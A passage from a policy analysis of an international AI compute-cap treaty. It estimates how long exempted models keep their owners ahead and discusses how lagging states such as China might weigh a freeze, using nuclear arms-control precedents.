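Lagging states would have to rely on declarations to learn of unreleased models, which their owners have reasons to keep secret. Competitors could learn from a register entry how far ahead a developer is, and an entry for a military model would reveal that a programme exists. Disclosing a full training transcript would be far more damaging, because the weights and training methods are an AI company's core assets.

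States have accepted disclosures like this before. Scher and colleagues point out that the 1991 START treaty included a classified agreement to exchange site diagrams and the coordinates of strategic weapons. The IAEA let South Africa withhold the names of its foreign uranium suppliers, although inspectors then couldn't examine the shipping documents.

A register of models could also have a confidential part. For an unreleased model, other states might see only the fingerprint, the date and a range for the training computation. The owner would keep the transcript until inspectors had a reason to test it. Inspectors could then use what Shavit calls a trusted cluster, a group of chips that both sides have checked and that has no outside connection, so little except the result leaves it. Military owners would prefer to hide even the existence of these entries, but then State C could not know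 how many models it was agreeing to exempt.

Inspectors are more likely to detect an undeclared model when its owner uses it on a large scale. An unregistered model would be noticeable in a monitored data centre, but a copy stored on a disk elsewhere would not. A treaty can therefore promise lagging states reasonable confidence that a rival isn't running undeclared models in monitored data centres, but it should not promise that no such models exist.

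## Estimating how much of the leader's advantage an exemption preserves

A lagging state that accepts its rivals' declarations still has to estimate how much an exemption would disadvantage it. State A's model took fifty times as much computation to train as the treaty allows State C to use for a new one. But training methods improve, so a model within the threshold may eventually perform as well. After that, State A keeps only what it gained from its model in the meantime.

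### How an old model keeps its owner ahead

The most obvious advantage is direct use. A's companies and armed forces can have the model write software, analyse intelligence or look for weaknesses in C's networks, and C can't get the same work from its own models. This advantage ends when C has an equally good model, although A would keep some of the results, such as secrets it had already stolen. A probably also has more chips, so it could run more copies even after C caught up, but it would have that advantage without an exemption.

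The model also earns money. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026, and that Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025. Much of this revenue goes into chips. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in 2023. Under the treaty, A's developer could spend its revenue on staff, experiments and chips to serve customers, but not on a training run above the threshold. That revenue would therefore buy less new capability than it does today, at least until the treaty ended and the developer could use the same chips for a huge training run.

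Users also produce data that the developer can use to train later models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers may pull ahead by applying reinforcement learning directly to user feedback, which publishers of open-weight models mostly never see. A's developer could also distil the exempt model into a new one that complies with the threshold. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training computation. If only A's developer could do this, because A refused C access, part of the exempt model's advantage would carry over into A's new models.

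An exempt model can also help its owner do AI research. This matters most in the long run, because better methods improve every later model.

### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

The best evidence on how much current models speed up AI research comes from a METR team that worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the team's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised the team.

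The published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

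The team guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Outsiders can't check the 80% estimate because Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. AI presumably helped mostly by making human researchers faster, since it could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. OpenAI shows weaker signs of the same effect. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that the share of working days on which contributors to OpenAI's coding tool completed very demanding changes rose from about 2% to 8% in a year.

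Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster the researchers must be working. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The argument has three steps:

1. Capability depends on training compute and on how efficiently developers use it. If capability improves twice as fast while compute grows at its old rate, efficiency must be improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 because the measurement is uncertain.
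2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that figure, or about 4 to 9 times.
3. Researchers use up the easy discoveries sooner, so labour has to keep getting faster just to hold the new pace. Cotra's guess for the current speed-up is about tenfold.

Both of the later steps suggest that A's exempt model would help less under a treaty than Anthropic's models help now. A treaty that cut A's computation for experiments to a tenth would cancel a tenfold gain in labour, since √(10 × 0.1) = 1. Anthropic also keeps getting better models to do research with, whereas A's would stay about as good as it was, so the acceleration would fade as discoveries got harder. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration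 over the next year, but that finding is about a company free to train larger models.

Even a temporary boost could matter. Suppose training efficiency would normally triple each year, and A's exempt model lets A make 2.5 years of progress in one. After a year, A's methods would be 3^2.5, or about 16, times as efficient as before, while C's would be three times as efficient. A new model that A trained exactly at the threshold would then match a model that C trained with about five times the permitted computation. This assumes that A keeps its methods secret and that C gets no help from AI. C could use open-weight models for research, so the gap would be smaller. But the exemption for one old model would still give A an advantage in new models that comply fully with the treaty.

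### The catch-up time

A's advantage from direct use lasts until a new model trained at the threshold matches the exempt one. A standard way to compare models trained in different years is by "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some starting date. Anson Ho explains this measure in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

Suppose methods become *g* times as efficient each year. After *T* years, a new model trained at the threshold has effective compute equal to the threshold multiplied by g^T. It matches an existing model once g^T equals *R*, the existing model's training compute divided by the threshold. Taking logarithms gives the catch-up time:

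T = ln(R) / ln(g)

R is 50 for A's model and 5 for B's. If g is 3, T is about 3.6 years (3.91/1.10) for A's model and about 1.5 years for B's. If g is 10, A's model is matched after 1.7 years and B's after 0.7.

A's model is ten times larger than B's, but because of the logarithm it keeps its owner ahead for only about 2.4 times as long. If g is 3, each further tenfold increase in size adds another 2.1 years.

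The catch-up time starts when the developer finishes training the model, not when the treaty takes effect. If A finished its model at signature and the treaty entered into force 18 months later, A would then have about two years of advantage left and B would have none. This assumes that signature is the cutoff date. If A could instead keep training until entry into force and finish a model of 5.6×10^27 FLOP, R would be 560 and A would have nearly six years of advantage left.

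### Estimates of training efficiency

The catch-up time depends heavily on g, and published estimates of g vary widely. The table includes GPT-6 Astra, which took just under 10^27 FLOP to train and so has an R of about 100 under the example treaty.

| Estimate | Yearly gain (g) | State A's model | State B's model | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments on old and new methods | 2.23 | 4.9 years | 2.0 years | 5.7 years |
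| Older estimates, as cited by MIRI | 3 | 3.6 years | 1.5 years | 4.2 years |
| Dario Amodei's guess in 2025 | 4 | 2.8 years | 1.2 years | 3.3 years |
| Epoch AI's best guess, February 2026 | 10 | 1.7 years | 0.7 years | 2.0 years |
| MIRI's expectation for the coming year | 20 | 1.3 years | 0.5 years | 1.5 years |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects several of the lower figures. One is based on the falling price of using models. Because prices also fall when chips get cheaper or companies compete harder, the researchers looked only at open models and divided out the fall in hardware prices. This left a gain of about threefold a year.

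MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate. It combines Epoch AI's figures for training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another average of many benchmarks. For each level of capability, the author fitted a line through the models that reached it with successively less compute. The compute required fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold a year on an average weighted by the author's judgement. The author expects it to fall about 20-fold over the next year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

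This method suits a treaty because it measures how quickly developers can match a level that somebody has already reached. But each line has only a few points, and Ho mentions one such fit that implied an implausible gain of 30,000-fold a year. Ho's own best guess of 10-fold a year has an 80% interval of 2 to 50, which puts the catch-up time for A's model between one and 5.6 years.

OpenAI trained GPT-3 and the much later gpt-oss-20b with about the same amount of compute, yet the newer model does far better on a broad test of knowledge. Ho uses the relationship between training compute and scores on that test among earlier GPT models to estimate that the improvement was equivalent to multiplying training compute by two to five each year. This is only one pair of models, but the comparison resembles the situation under a treaty that held training compute constant for years.

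### Why efficiency might improve more slowly under a treaty

All of these estimates come from a period when developers kept enlarging their training runs, and some methods save more computation in larger runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI (2025)* compared the transformer, the network design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16. Some of the measured progress may therefore have come from using the same few inventions in ever larger runs, and a cap would end that part of the progress.

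The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so applying the result to a threshold of 10^25 means extrapolating across seven orders of magnitude. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks (2025)*, which estimated efficiency from existing models, had too little data to tell whether gains depend on scale. Ho also points out that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily. A cap on training compute would not stop developers from improving their data.

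Progress could also be uneven. In the same experiments, the change from LSTMs to transformers accounted for 72% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, at the amounts of computation developers used in 2023. If a treaty fell between two inventions of that size, C might make little progress for years and then catch up suddenly.

A gradual slowdown in efficiency gains could leave A ahead permanently. If efficiency triples in the treaty's first year, but the gain on a logarithmic scale halves every year after that, the total gain can never exceed ninefold (3^(1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …)). New models would match B's after about 1.9 years but would never match A's.

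The treaty could also slow progress deliberately. Under MIRI's example agreement, monitored training runs could use algorithms from before the agreement but not newer ones, and other clauses restrict research into better algorithms. If these restrictions worked, g would approach 1 and its logarithm would approach zero. At a gain of 10% a year, matching A's model would take 41 years, and with no gain the gap would never close.

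Aguirre's proposal to lower the cap as algorithms improve would have the same effect without restricting research. If methods become three times as efficient each year and the cap falls threefold each year, new models stay at the same effective compute. An exemption would therefore preserve A's lead longest under the treaties that best keep AI capability from growing. The drafters of those treaties have more reason than others to put an expiry date on the exemption.

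### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats the existing model as fixed, but its owner can improve it with better software, more inference compute and whatever further training the treaty allows. If these improvements multiplied the effective compute of A's model by 1.5 each year and g were 3, new models would gain on it by a factor of only 2 a year. The catch-up time would rise from 3.6 years to 5.6. A tight cap on further training would therefore shorten A's advantage.

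The formula also assumes that whoever trains the new model has the best methods available, but C might not. If its developers learn of each improvement a year late, C catches up a year later than the formula suggests. A's developers would have the new methods at once. In the earlier example, where the exempt model sped up their research, they could train a better legal model after 1.4 years. A would then have little reason to keep using the old model, but C would still need over two more years to match it.

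Two models with the same average score can also be good at different things. New models might match A's at mathematics within a year but take much longer to match it at finding software flaws, which might matter more to a defence ministry.

### How far behind the followers are now

Measured gaps between today's models are much shorter than most of these catch-up times. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It measures the lag by comparing the release dates of open and closed models with equal scores on its capabilities index. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and 7 points.

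Other methods give different answers:

- *How far behind are open models?* used about 110 results on 17 benchmarks. The lag was four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't have trained on.
- *How far behind is open-source AI?* looked for the earliest closed model with the same score on the Artificial Analysis index. By mid-2026 the gap was between two and three and a half months.

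The two analyses also disagree about the past. The first found its smallest gap around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, while the second found its largest, nearly ten months, with DeepSeek V3, released a month earlier. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* scored V3 almost level with GPT-4o, which was then about seven months old. A negotiator should give little weight to a difference of a few months between such estimates. The result on private tests is probably a better measure of useful ability, because it is harder to train a model specifically for unpublished questions.

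The lag of open-weight models also roughly indicates how far behind China is, since Chinese developers make most of the best ones. *How far behind is open-source AI?* attributes the smaller gap to releases from DeepSeek, Kimi, Z AI and MiniMax, all Chinese. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, uses a direct estimate that puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones.

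All of these figures compare released models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that adding recent internal models raised the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. A developer that holds back its best models has a longer lead than its released models show, and an exemption for unreleased models would preserve that extra lead too.

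More importantly, followers have kept the gap short partly by training larger models, which the treaty would forbid. If the leader's training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, its effective compute grows 15-fold a year, or 15^(7/12) ≈ 4.8-fold over its seven-month lead. Suppose the treaty sets the threshold at the size of the follower's largest model. The follower can then close the gap only through efficiency, which takes ln(4.8)/ln(3) ≈ 1.4 years, or about 17 months. If efficiency instead grows tenfold a year (g = 10), the same calculation gives 12 months. The cap would roughly double the time China needs to match the best American models that existed when it took effect, although those models would at least stop getting larger.

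Old models age quickly today, mostly because their own developers replace them. Interconnects argues that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up. Under a treaty, the best models would improve little or not at all, so followers could reach their level. But A's model would also remain the best in the world for longer than any model does now.

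On current evidence, a cap on computation alone would not entrench A permanently. Planning for a g of 3 to 10 seems reasonable, because the higher estimates include gains from distillation and from larger runs that a treaty might prevent. B's advantage would then last about a year and A's two to four years. Ageing is therefore a good answer to critics of B's exemption but a weaker one to critics of A's, because four years with a better model is long enough to win markets and get ahead in research. It is no answer at all if the treaty also stops algorithmic progress.

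### How long the treaty lasts

Whether two or four years is a long time depends on how long the treaty lasts. Finke recommends that an agreement on a compute cap run for five years, while a new organisation works out the conditions for safely relaxing the cap. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Five years is short by the standards of arms control. The 1991 START treaty had a term of 15 years, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25.

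If A's model is new when the treaty takes effect and g is 3, A stays ahead for 3.6 of the five years. By the end, a new model at the threshold has 243 times the effective compute of one trained at the start, and almost five times that of A's old model. If the treaty lasted only two years, C's best new model would still have less than a fifth of the effective compute of A's when the treaty expired. If research controls held g to 1.1, C would be 31-fold behind after five years and still 26-fold after the extension. A short treaty therefore favours A unless algorithms improve very fast, while C benefits from a longer one only if it allows algorithms to improve.

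Finke expects the parties to relax the agreement by raising the limit in steps, which would also help C catch up. If they raised the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP after two years, a new model could match A's immediately at a g of 3, instead of 19 months later. But if the cap ended, A could start a far larger run on the first day, using chips bought with revenue from its exempt model. Finke warns that developers who expect an agreement to lapse could spend its last years preparing for such a run. In that case, the revenue and research A gained from the exemption would matter more than the old model.

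A state might also leave the treaty early. Finke would allow withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, chiefly in case a country outside the agreement starts to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. If A withdrew on those terms, it would keep its exempt model and could soon train a larger one, while C might have to build new data centres before it could respond.

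The draft by Scher and colleagues would make leaving much harder. It requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must help the others certify that it will be unable to train or deploy dangerous AI, including systems above the agreement's thresholds. Read literally, this covers A's exempt model. A could use the model while it remained a party but would have to give it up on leaving, so the exemption would also give A a reason to stay.

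## Negotiating the cutoff date with states that are behind

Any cutoff date lets State A keep a model that State C may not build. C will sign only if it prefers this arrangement to having no treaty, so its decision depends as much on how it expects the AI race to go without one as on the wording of the exemption.

### The lagging state's choice

Suppose first that there will be no treaty unless C joins, so that refusing means everyone keeps racing. C should accept if:

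F + S > pP + (1 − p)W − K

- F is the value to C of a frozen gap.
- S is the value of lower shared risk.
- P is the value of parity with the leader.
- W is the value of a wider gap.
- p is C's chance of catching up if it races.
- K is the cost of racing.

With invented values of F = 50, S = 5, P = 100, W = 20 and K = 10, accepting is worth 55 and racing is worth 80p + 10. C accepts when p is below 45/80, or 56%. If the treaty also constrains A's models, a frozen gap hurts C less, so F is higher. If F is 70, C accepts when p is below 65/80, or 81%.

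A freeze can therefore suit a state that expects to fall further behind. If C thinks it has a 30% chance of catching up, racing is worth only 34 to it. The frozen gap is worse for C than parity, but better than the wider gap it thinks is more likely. The freeze becomes more attractive if losing the race would be worse. If W is 0 instead of 20, C accepts the freeze at any p below 65%. The frozen gap should also shrink as better algorithms let new models match A's old one, unless the treaty prevents that too.

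Adding 20 points to S or K has the same effect as adding 20 to F. In principle, a leading state could win C over by offering concessions, showing that the danger is real, or making the race more expensive. But C knows its own estimate of p much better than A does, and it has good reason to exaggerate it, because a state that seems likely to catch up can demand more.

The formula leaves out the possibility that A and B sign without C. A and B would then stop new training at the threshold while C continued past it, so p would rise sharply, and C would gain some of the added safety without limiting its own training. Miotti's 2023 draft has this weakness because it would enter into force after only two ratifications. A would do better to make its obligations conditional on C joining.

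### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's date

Article IX of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968, 18 months after the cutoff, so no government could rush a test to qualify. A nuclear explosion is also a good qualifying event because other countries can usually detect it.

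China first tested a nuclear bomb in October 1964, so the NPT's cutoff date gave it a privileged status in a treaty it had no part in drafting. The government in Beijing did not hold China's seat at the United Nations until 1971. It denounced the treaty as a scheme by the two superpowers to keep their nuclear monopoly, and joined only in 1992.

By the time China joined the NPT, membership required little of it. The treaty forbade China to help other countries get nuclear weapons but put no limit on its own arsenal. China tested its first hydrogen bomb in June 1967, after the cutoff, and outside estimates for 2025 gave it about 600 warheads. The NPT exempts states rather than particular weapons. A compute treaty that exempted "states with frontier models" would likewise let those states keep adding models, while one that exempted only the models named in a register would at least prevent that.

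India missed the cutoff because it had not tested a bomb, though it had a reactor and a plant that could extract plutonium. During the negotiations, its diplomats wanted the nuclear powers to stop making weapons at the same time as other states promised not to start. India co-sponsored a 1965 General Assembly resolution that called for an "acceptable balance" of obligations between the two groups. It also wanted protection against China, which had defeated it in a border war in 1962. The final treaty did not freeze the nuclear powers' weapons production or give India a security guarantee it would accept, so India refused to sign.

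India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and several more in 1998, but the NPT's cutoff date has not changed, so India could join only by giving up its weapons. But in 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports, exempted India from its ban on civil nuclear trade with countries that do not accept full inspections. India got one of the main benefits of membership without joining. A lagging state could conclude that it would gain by holding out, although India had to wait 34 years after its first test.

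States without nuclear weapons received several things in return for their promise:

- Article IV recognised their right to civil nuclear technology and promised them the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge.
- Article VI obliged all parties to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament, but gave no deadline.
- Article X limited the treaty's initial term to 25 years, and Article VIII provided for reviews every five years. The American and Soviet drafts of 1967 had no end date, but allies such as Italy pressed for one.
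- In a separate Security Council resolution, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain promised to seek immediate help for any non-nuclear party that faced nuclear aggression.

For most countries this was a good bargain. They had little prospect of building a bomb, and the treaty bound neighbours who might have built one. The formula leaves out the benefit of binding neighbours, because it compares C only with the leader. If C worries more about B than about A, a treaty that stops B may be attractive even if it leaves A far ahead. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed, and each had a dangerous rival and a fair chance of making a weapon. Likewise, the states most likely to refuse a compute treaty are those most capable of training a frontier model.

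### Pakistan and existing stocks of bomb material

In the talks on a proposed fissile material treaty, a state with a good chance of catching up can also block progress. Fissile material here means the highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium that a nuclear weapon needs. In 1993, the UN General Assembly called for a ban on producing more of it for weapons. In March 1995, the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva agreed on a mandate to negotiate the ban. The Conference now has 65 members and decides by consensus.

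Gerald Shannon, the Canadian ambassador who drafted the mandate, could not get members to agree about existing stocks. The mandate covered only production, but his report recorded that any delegation could still raise stocks during the talks. This let everyone accept the mandate without settling the main dispute. A committee met for a few weeks in 1998. In May 2009 members agreed to start again, but Pakistan blocked this, and negotiations have still not begun.

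Pakistan objects that a ban on new production would leave it permanently behind India. It counts India's weapons material and several tonnes of plutonium from Indian power reactors that international inspectors do not monitor. It argues that the 2008 exemption made matters worse by letting India run civil reactors on imported uranium and save its own for bombs. Pakistan therefore wants the treaty to reduce existing stocks as well. India and the main nuclear powers have resisted this. The United States, Russia, Britain and France stopped producing material for weapons long ago and still have large Cold War stocks, so a production ban would barely affect them.

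The objection is reasonable, but Pakistan has also used the time to catch up. It started three more plutonium-producing reactors between about 2010 and 2015. Outside estimates of its arsenal rose from under 100 warheads in 2009 to about 170 in 2025, close to India's 180. A state that expects to close a gap within a few years has good reason to refuse a freeze now, even if it would accept the same freeze later. C could likewise keep arguing about fairness while it trained AI models to reach parity.

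C's complaint would be weaker than Pakistan's in one respect, because old plutonium is still usable in a bomb, whereas new AI models can eventually match an old one with less computation. But if the treaty also restricted research into better algorithms, C's position would be much like Pakistan's. Under the negotiating rules, no single lagging state should be able to block the drafting of an AI treaty, though A will still want to know before it signs whether its main rival will join.

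### The 2026 dispute over slowing down

Americans and Chinese argued about a similar bargain in the autumn of 2026, although nobody had proposed a specific clause on existing models. On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Under its three-step plan, companies would give outside evaluators access like that of employees, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on standards and speed, and their governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

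Amodei wanted time to make models safer, without stopping training, and thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He also wrote that the United States could join a coordinated slowdown without losing its lead in AI. That would reassure an American official, but a Chinese official would take it to mean that China stays behind.

Amodei's remarks on China were less conciliatory. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) explains that he argued democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He also asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). His follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), summarises his third step as coordination with China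 on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". The plan would thus give China a safer world, but nothing to make being behind easier to accept.

China's government replied within two days. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) quotes the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun, who said that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. Guo called for "open and inclusive development". The commerce ministry went further and called the essay proof that the US was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan, who cites the state-backed Global Times. The phrase "Cold War playbook", sometimes attributed to the government, comes from a Global Times editorial, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026).

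Guo reportedly criticised the Americans' tone without ruling out an agreement. Experts in the Global Times were blunter. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), the telecom analyst Ma Jihua argued that when a leading country finds it harder to stay ahead, it wants everyone else to slow down. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, thought American companies and politicians both saw AI as the key to preserving US dominance. Xiang Ligang, another technology commentator, pointed out to the same newspaper that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly seeking to widen the American lead.

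The Global Times chose these experts, so their agreement is better evidence of the official line than of opinion among Chinese researchers. But the charge has some basis in American texts. Anthropic has written that the main task for the United States and its allies is to avoid squandering their advantage and to decide "not to make it easier" for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. An exemption for existing American models would look to Chinese officials like another attempt to preserve that advantage.

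Chinese sources disagree about how likely China is to catch up. Qi cites a Stanford report that puts the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at just 2.7%. But the same week, Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said American companies have so much computing power that they may perceive dangers Chinese developers cannot yet see (*'Speed up their pace'*, Stan, 2026). He concluded Chinese developers may need to speed up until they can "also feel the risks". Neither statement is a neutral estimate of p, since Huawei sells AI chips and the Global Times wanted to show that America was nervous.

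Xu's argument matters more for S, the value China puts on lower shared risk. If Chinese developers have to reach the frontier before they believe in the danger, S will be small just when a freeze would do the most good. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, attribute China's refusal to current geopolitics and think it may change once Chinese companies find evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. Sharing such evidence could be quicker than waiting for China to produce it. For instance, leading states could let Chinese scientists watch a dangerous-capability test without giving them the model's weights.

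The two governments have taken a small step in that direction. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown* (Forlini, 2026) reported before their September summit that experts did not expect a slowdown deal. The countries reached none, but they announced a dialogue on AI risks and a system for notifying each other of incidents. By December its status was unclear, according to *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026).

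On 2 December, senior Chinese researchers responded at a forum in Hong Kong. Gao Wen, who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national advisory committee on AI, said, "Development is paramount." *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him opposing restrictions on development "because of one concern or another". He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. A compute threshold restricts every large model whether or not it could do either, so it is close to the kind of rule he rejects. His laboratory also has a stake, because it helped build ERNIE 3.0 Titan, one of the first models above 10^24 FLOP.

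Some participants at the forum were open to regulation. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, but he also urged mandatory incident reporting and strict safety rules like those in aviation. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University warned that developers may not know in advance when a model will cross their own limits. International Business Times' *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI* (2026) describes the researchers as preferring targeted safeguards. This suggests that China might accept reviews of dangerous models, including its own, more readily than a cap that exempts mostly American models.

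### Permanent second place and the American lead

Goldstein and Salib (2026) say in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. The formula partly supports this, because a permanent gap lowers F and China has a much better chance of catching up than most lagging states do. But China might tolerate a gap that closed within a few years.

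Scher and colleagues seem to describe the opposite outcome when they admit that their plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". The two claims are compatible because they rest on different expectations of what would happen without a treaty. An American who expects the United States to pull further ahead would see a freeze as giving up that larger lead, while a Chinese official who expects to catch up would see it as locking in the current one.

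The treaty's other clauses also affect which of them is right. Despite their admission, Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms, and that restriction could preserve the American lead in models for as long as the treaty lasted. A Chinese negotiator should therefore read the research clause at least as closely as the exemption.

The United States also has a reason to bargain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, expects that reducing the risk from advanced AI to a very low level would take many years of slower development. The US lead is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary. This argument depends on how hard it is to make advanced AI safe, and Amodei is more optimistic about that. But if Lifland is right and the United States loses China's signature by refusing to compromise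 on a few existing models, it would probably also lose the time it needs to reduce the risk.

History may also make Chinese officials wary. A columnist in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* recalls telling someone in Beijing that the superpowers needed more than a decade to build nuclear coordination after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The person replied that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union". This is only one conversation, but it suggests that some in Beijing judge past arms control by which country won.

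### States far behind both powers

Most countries are much further behind than State C. Only four had a developer on Epoch AI's 2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP. If the example also included a State D whose largest model took 5×10^21 FLOP to train, D would need almost five years to reach the 10^25 FLOP threshold, even if its training runs grew fivefold a year. The treaty therefore wouldn't forbid anything D could do soon.

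Since p is close to zero for D, the formula implies that D should sign for almost any benefit. But D can stay out without racing. If the others sign, D gets the added safety anyway, and it can sell land and electricity to developers who want to escape the cap. A few large data centres in D could undermine the treaty. The parties would therefore need to control chip exports to non-members and reserve some benefits for members.

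D cares less about parity than about access. It would object to a treaty that made open-weight models illegal, because its companies may have no better models they can run themselves. It might also object if C received special concessions while D remained subject to rules it had no part in settling. Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* criticises Amodei's plan on related grounds, arguing that a system that excludes much of the world will struggle with verification and legitimacy. Inspectors need D's consent to visit its data centres, and D would be more likely to give it if it had a seat on the body that sends them and could use the best existing models at a fair price.

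### A later date or a one-time allowance

A lagging state may first ask for more time. The Montreal Protocol let developing countries that used little of the controlled chemicals delay compliance by ten years. China and India still held out until 1990, when richer countries agreed to create a fund to help pay for substitutes. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, to rise to $240 million if both countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The delay let China become the world's largest CFC producer for a time, but the phase-out eventually applied to China too.

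Ten years would be far too long for AI. Suppose A stops at signature with a hundredfold lead in effective computation, while C's largest training run keeps growing fivefold a year and its methods become three times as efficient each year. C's effective computation would then grow 15-fold a year, and its best model would match A's after about 1.7 years, since 15^1.7 ≈ 100. After 2.9 years, C would be using as much training computation as A had, but with methods 23 times as efficient. A generous delay would therefore let C take the lead from A, and would also attract foreign developers to C's data centres.

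A would object to being overtaken, and so would B, which would have to stop while C passed it. For safety, a later date is probably the worst concession, because it permits any number of new models and gives C a deadline to rush towards. If negotiators do offer a later date, they should also limit the size and number of new models.

A one-time allowance is easier to control. C could train a single model to roughly A's level at an inspected site, then follow the same cap as everyone else. Negotiators should set the allowance below the 5×10^26 FLOP that A used, because C would have better methods. If C trained 18 months after A and training efficiency tripled each year, C would need only 5×10^26 / 3^1.5, or just under 10^26 FLOP. Ten thousand H100s running at 40% of their peak could do that in about nine months. If efficiency grew tenfold each year, 1.6×10^25 FLOP would be enough. Inspectors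 could reduce the risk of overshooting by testing checkpoints and stopping the run when the model reached A's level.

Near-parity would raise F so much that C should accept, whatever it thinks of its chances. The safety risk is that one more highly capable model would exist, with weights that could be stolen, in a state that may have little experience of protecting them. B would ask for an allowance too, much as the dispute over the battleship Mutsu led to permission for four more new ships. A's government would have to explain why a treaty against dangerous training allowed its main rival to carry it out. Giving C a copy of A's model would avoid the new training run, but A would object to that even more.

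### Shared access to existing models

A could instead keep the weights of its exempt model and let C use the model. This is safer than an allowance because it adds no new frontier model. It would also suit D, which lacks the thousands of chips needed to use an allowance.

C's main objection would be that A could cut it off. This happened to India with nuclear fuel. In 1963, the United States agreed to supply India's Tarapur power station for 30 years. After India's 1974 nuclear test, Congress barred exports to countries without full inspections. American deliveries ended in the early 1980s, and France took over as supplier. C could also point to June 2026, when Washington used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models out of public access.

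A leading state's promise to give a state that is behind access to its model would be more credible if a third country ran the model on chips that both sides could inspect, with written rules for suspending a user. The leading state would also have to agree not to read the other state's requests, since the other state would not otherwise use the model for sensitive work. But then the leading state could not screen those requests for attempts to design weapons. Neutral operators might do the screening, although neither side would trust them with military secrets. Shared access is therefore most realistic for medicine, education and ordinary business.

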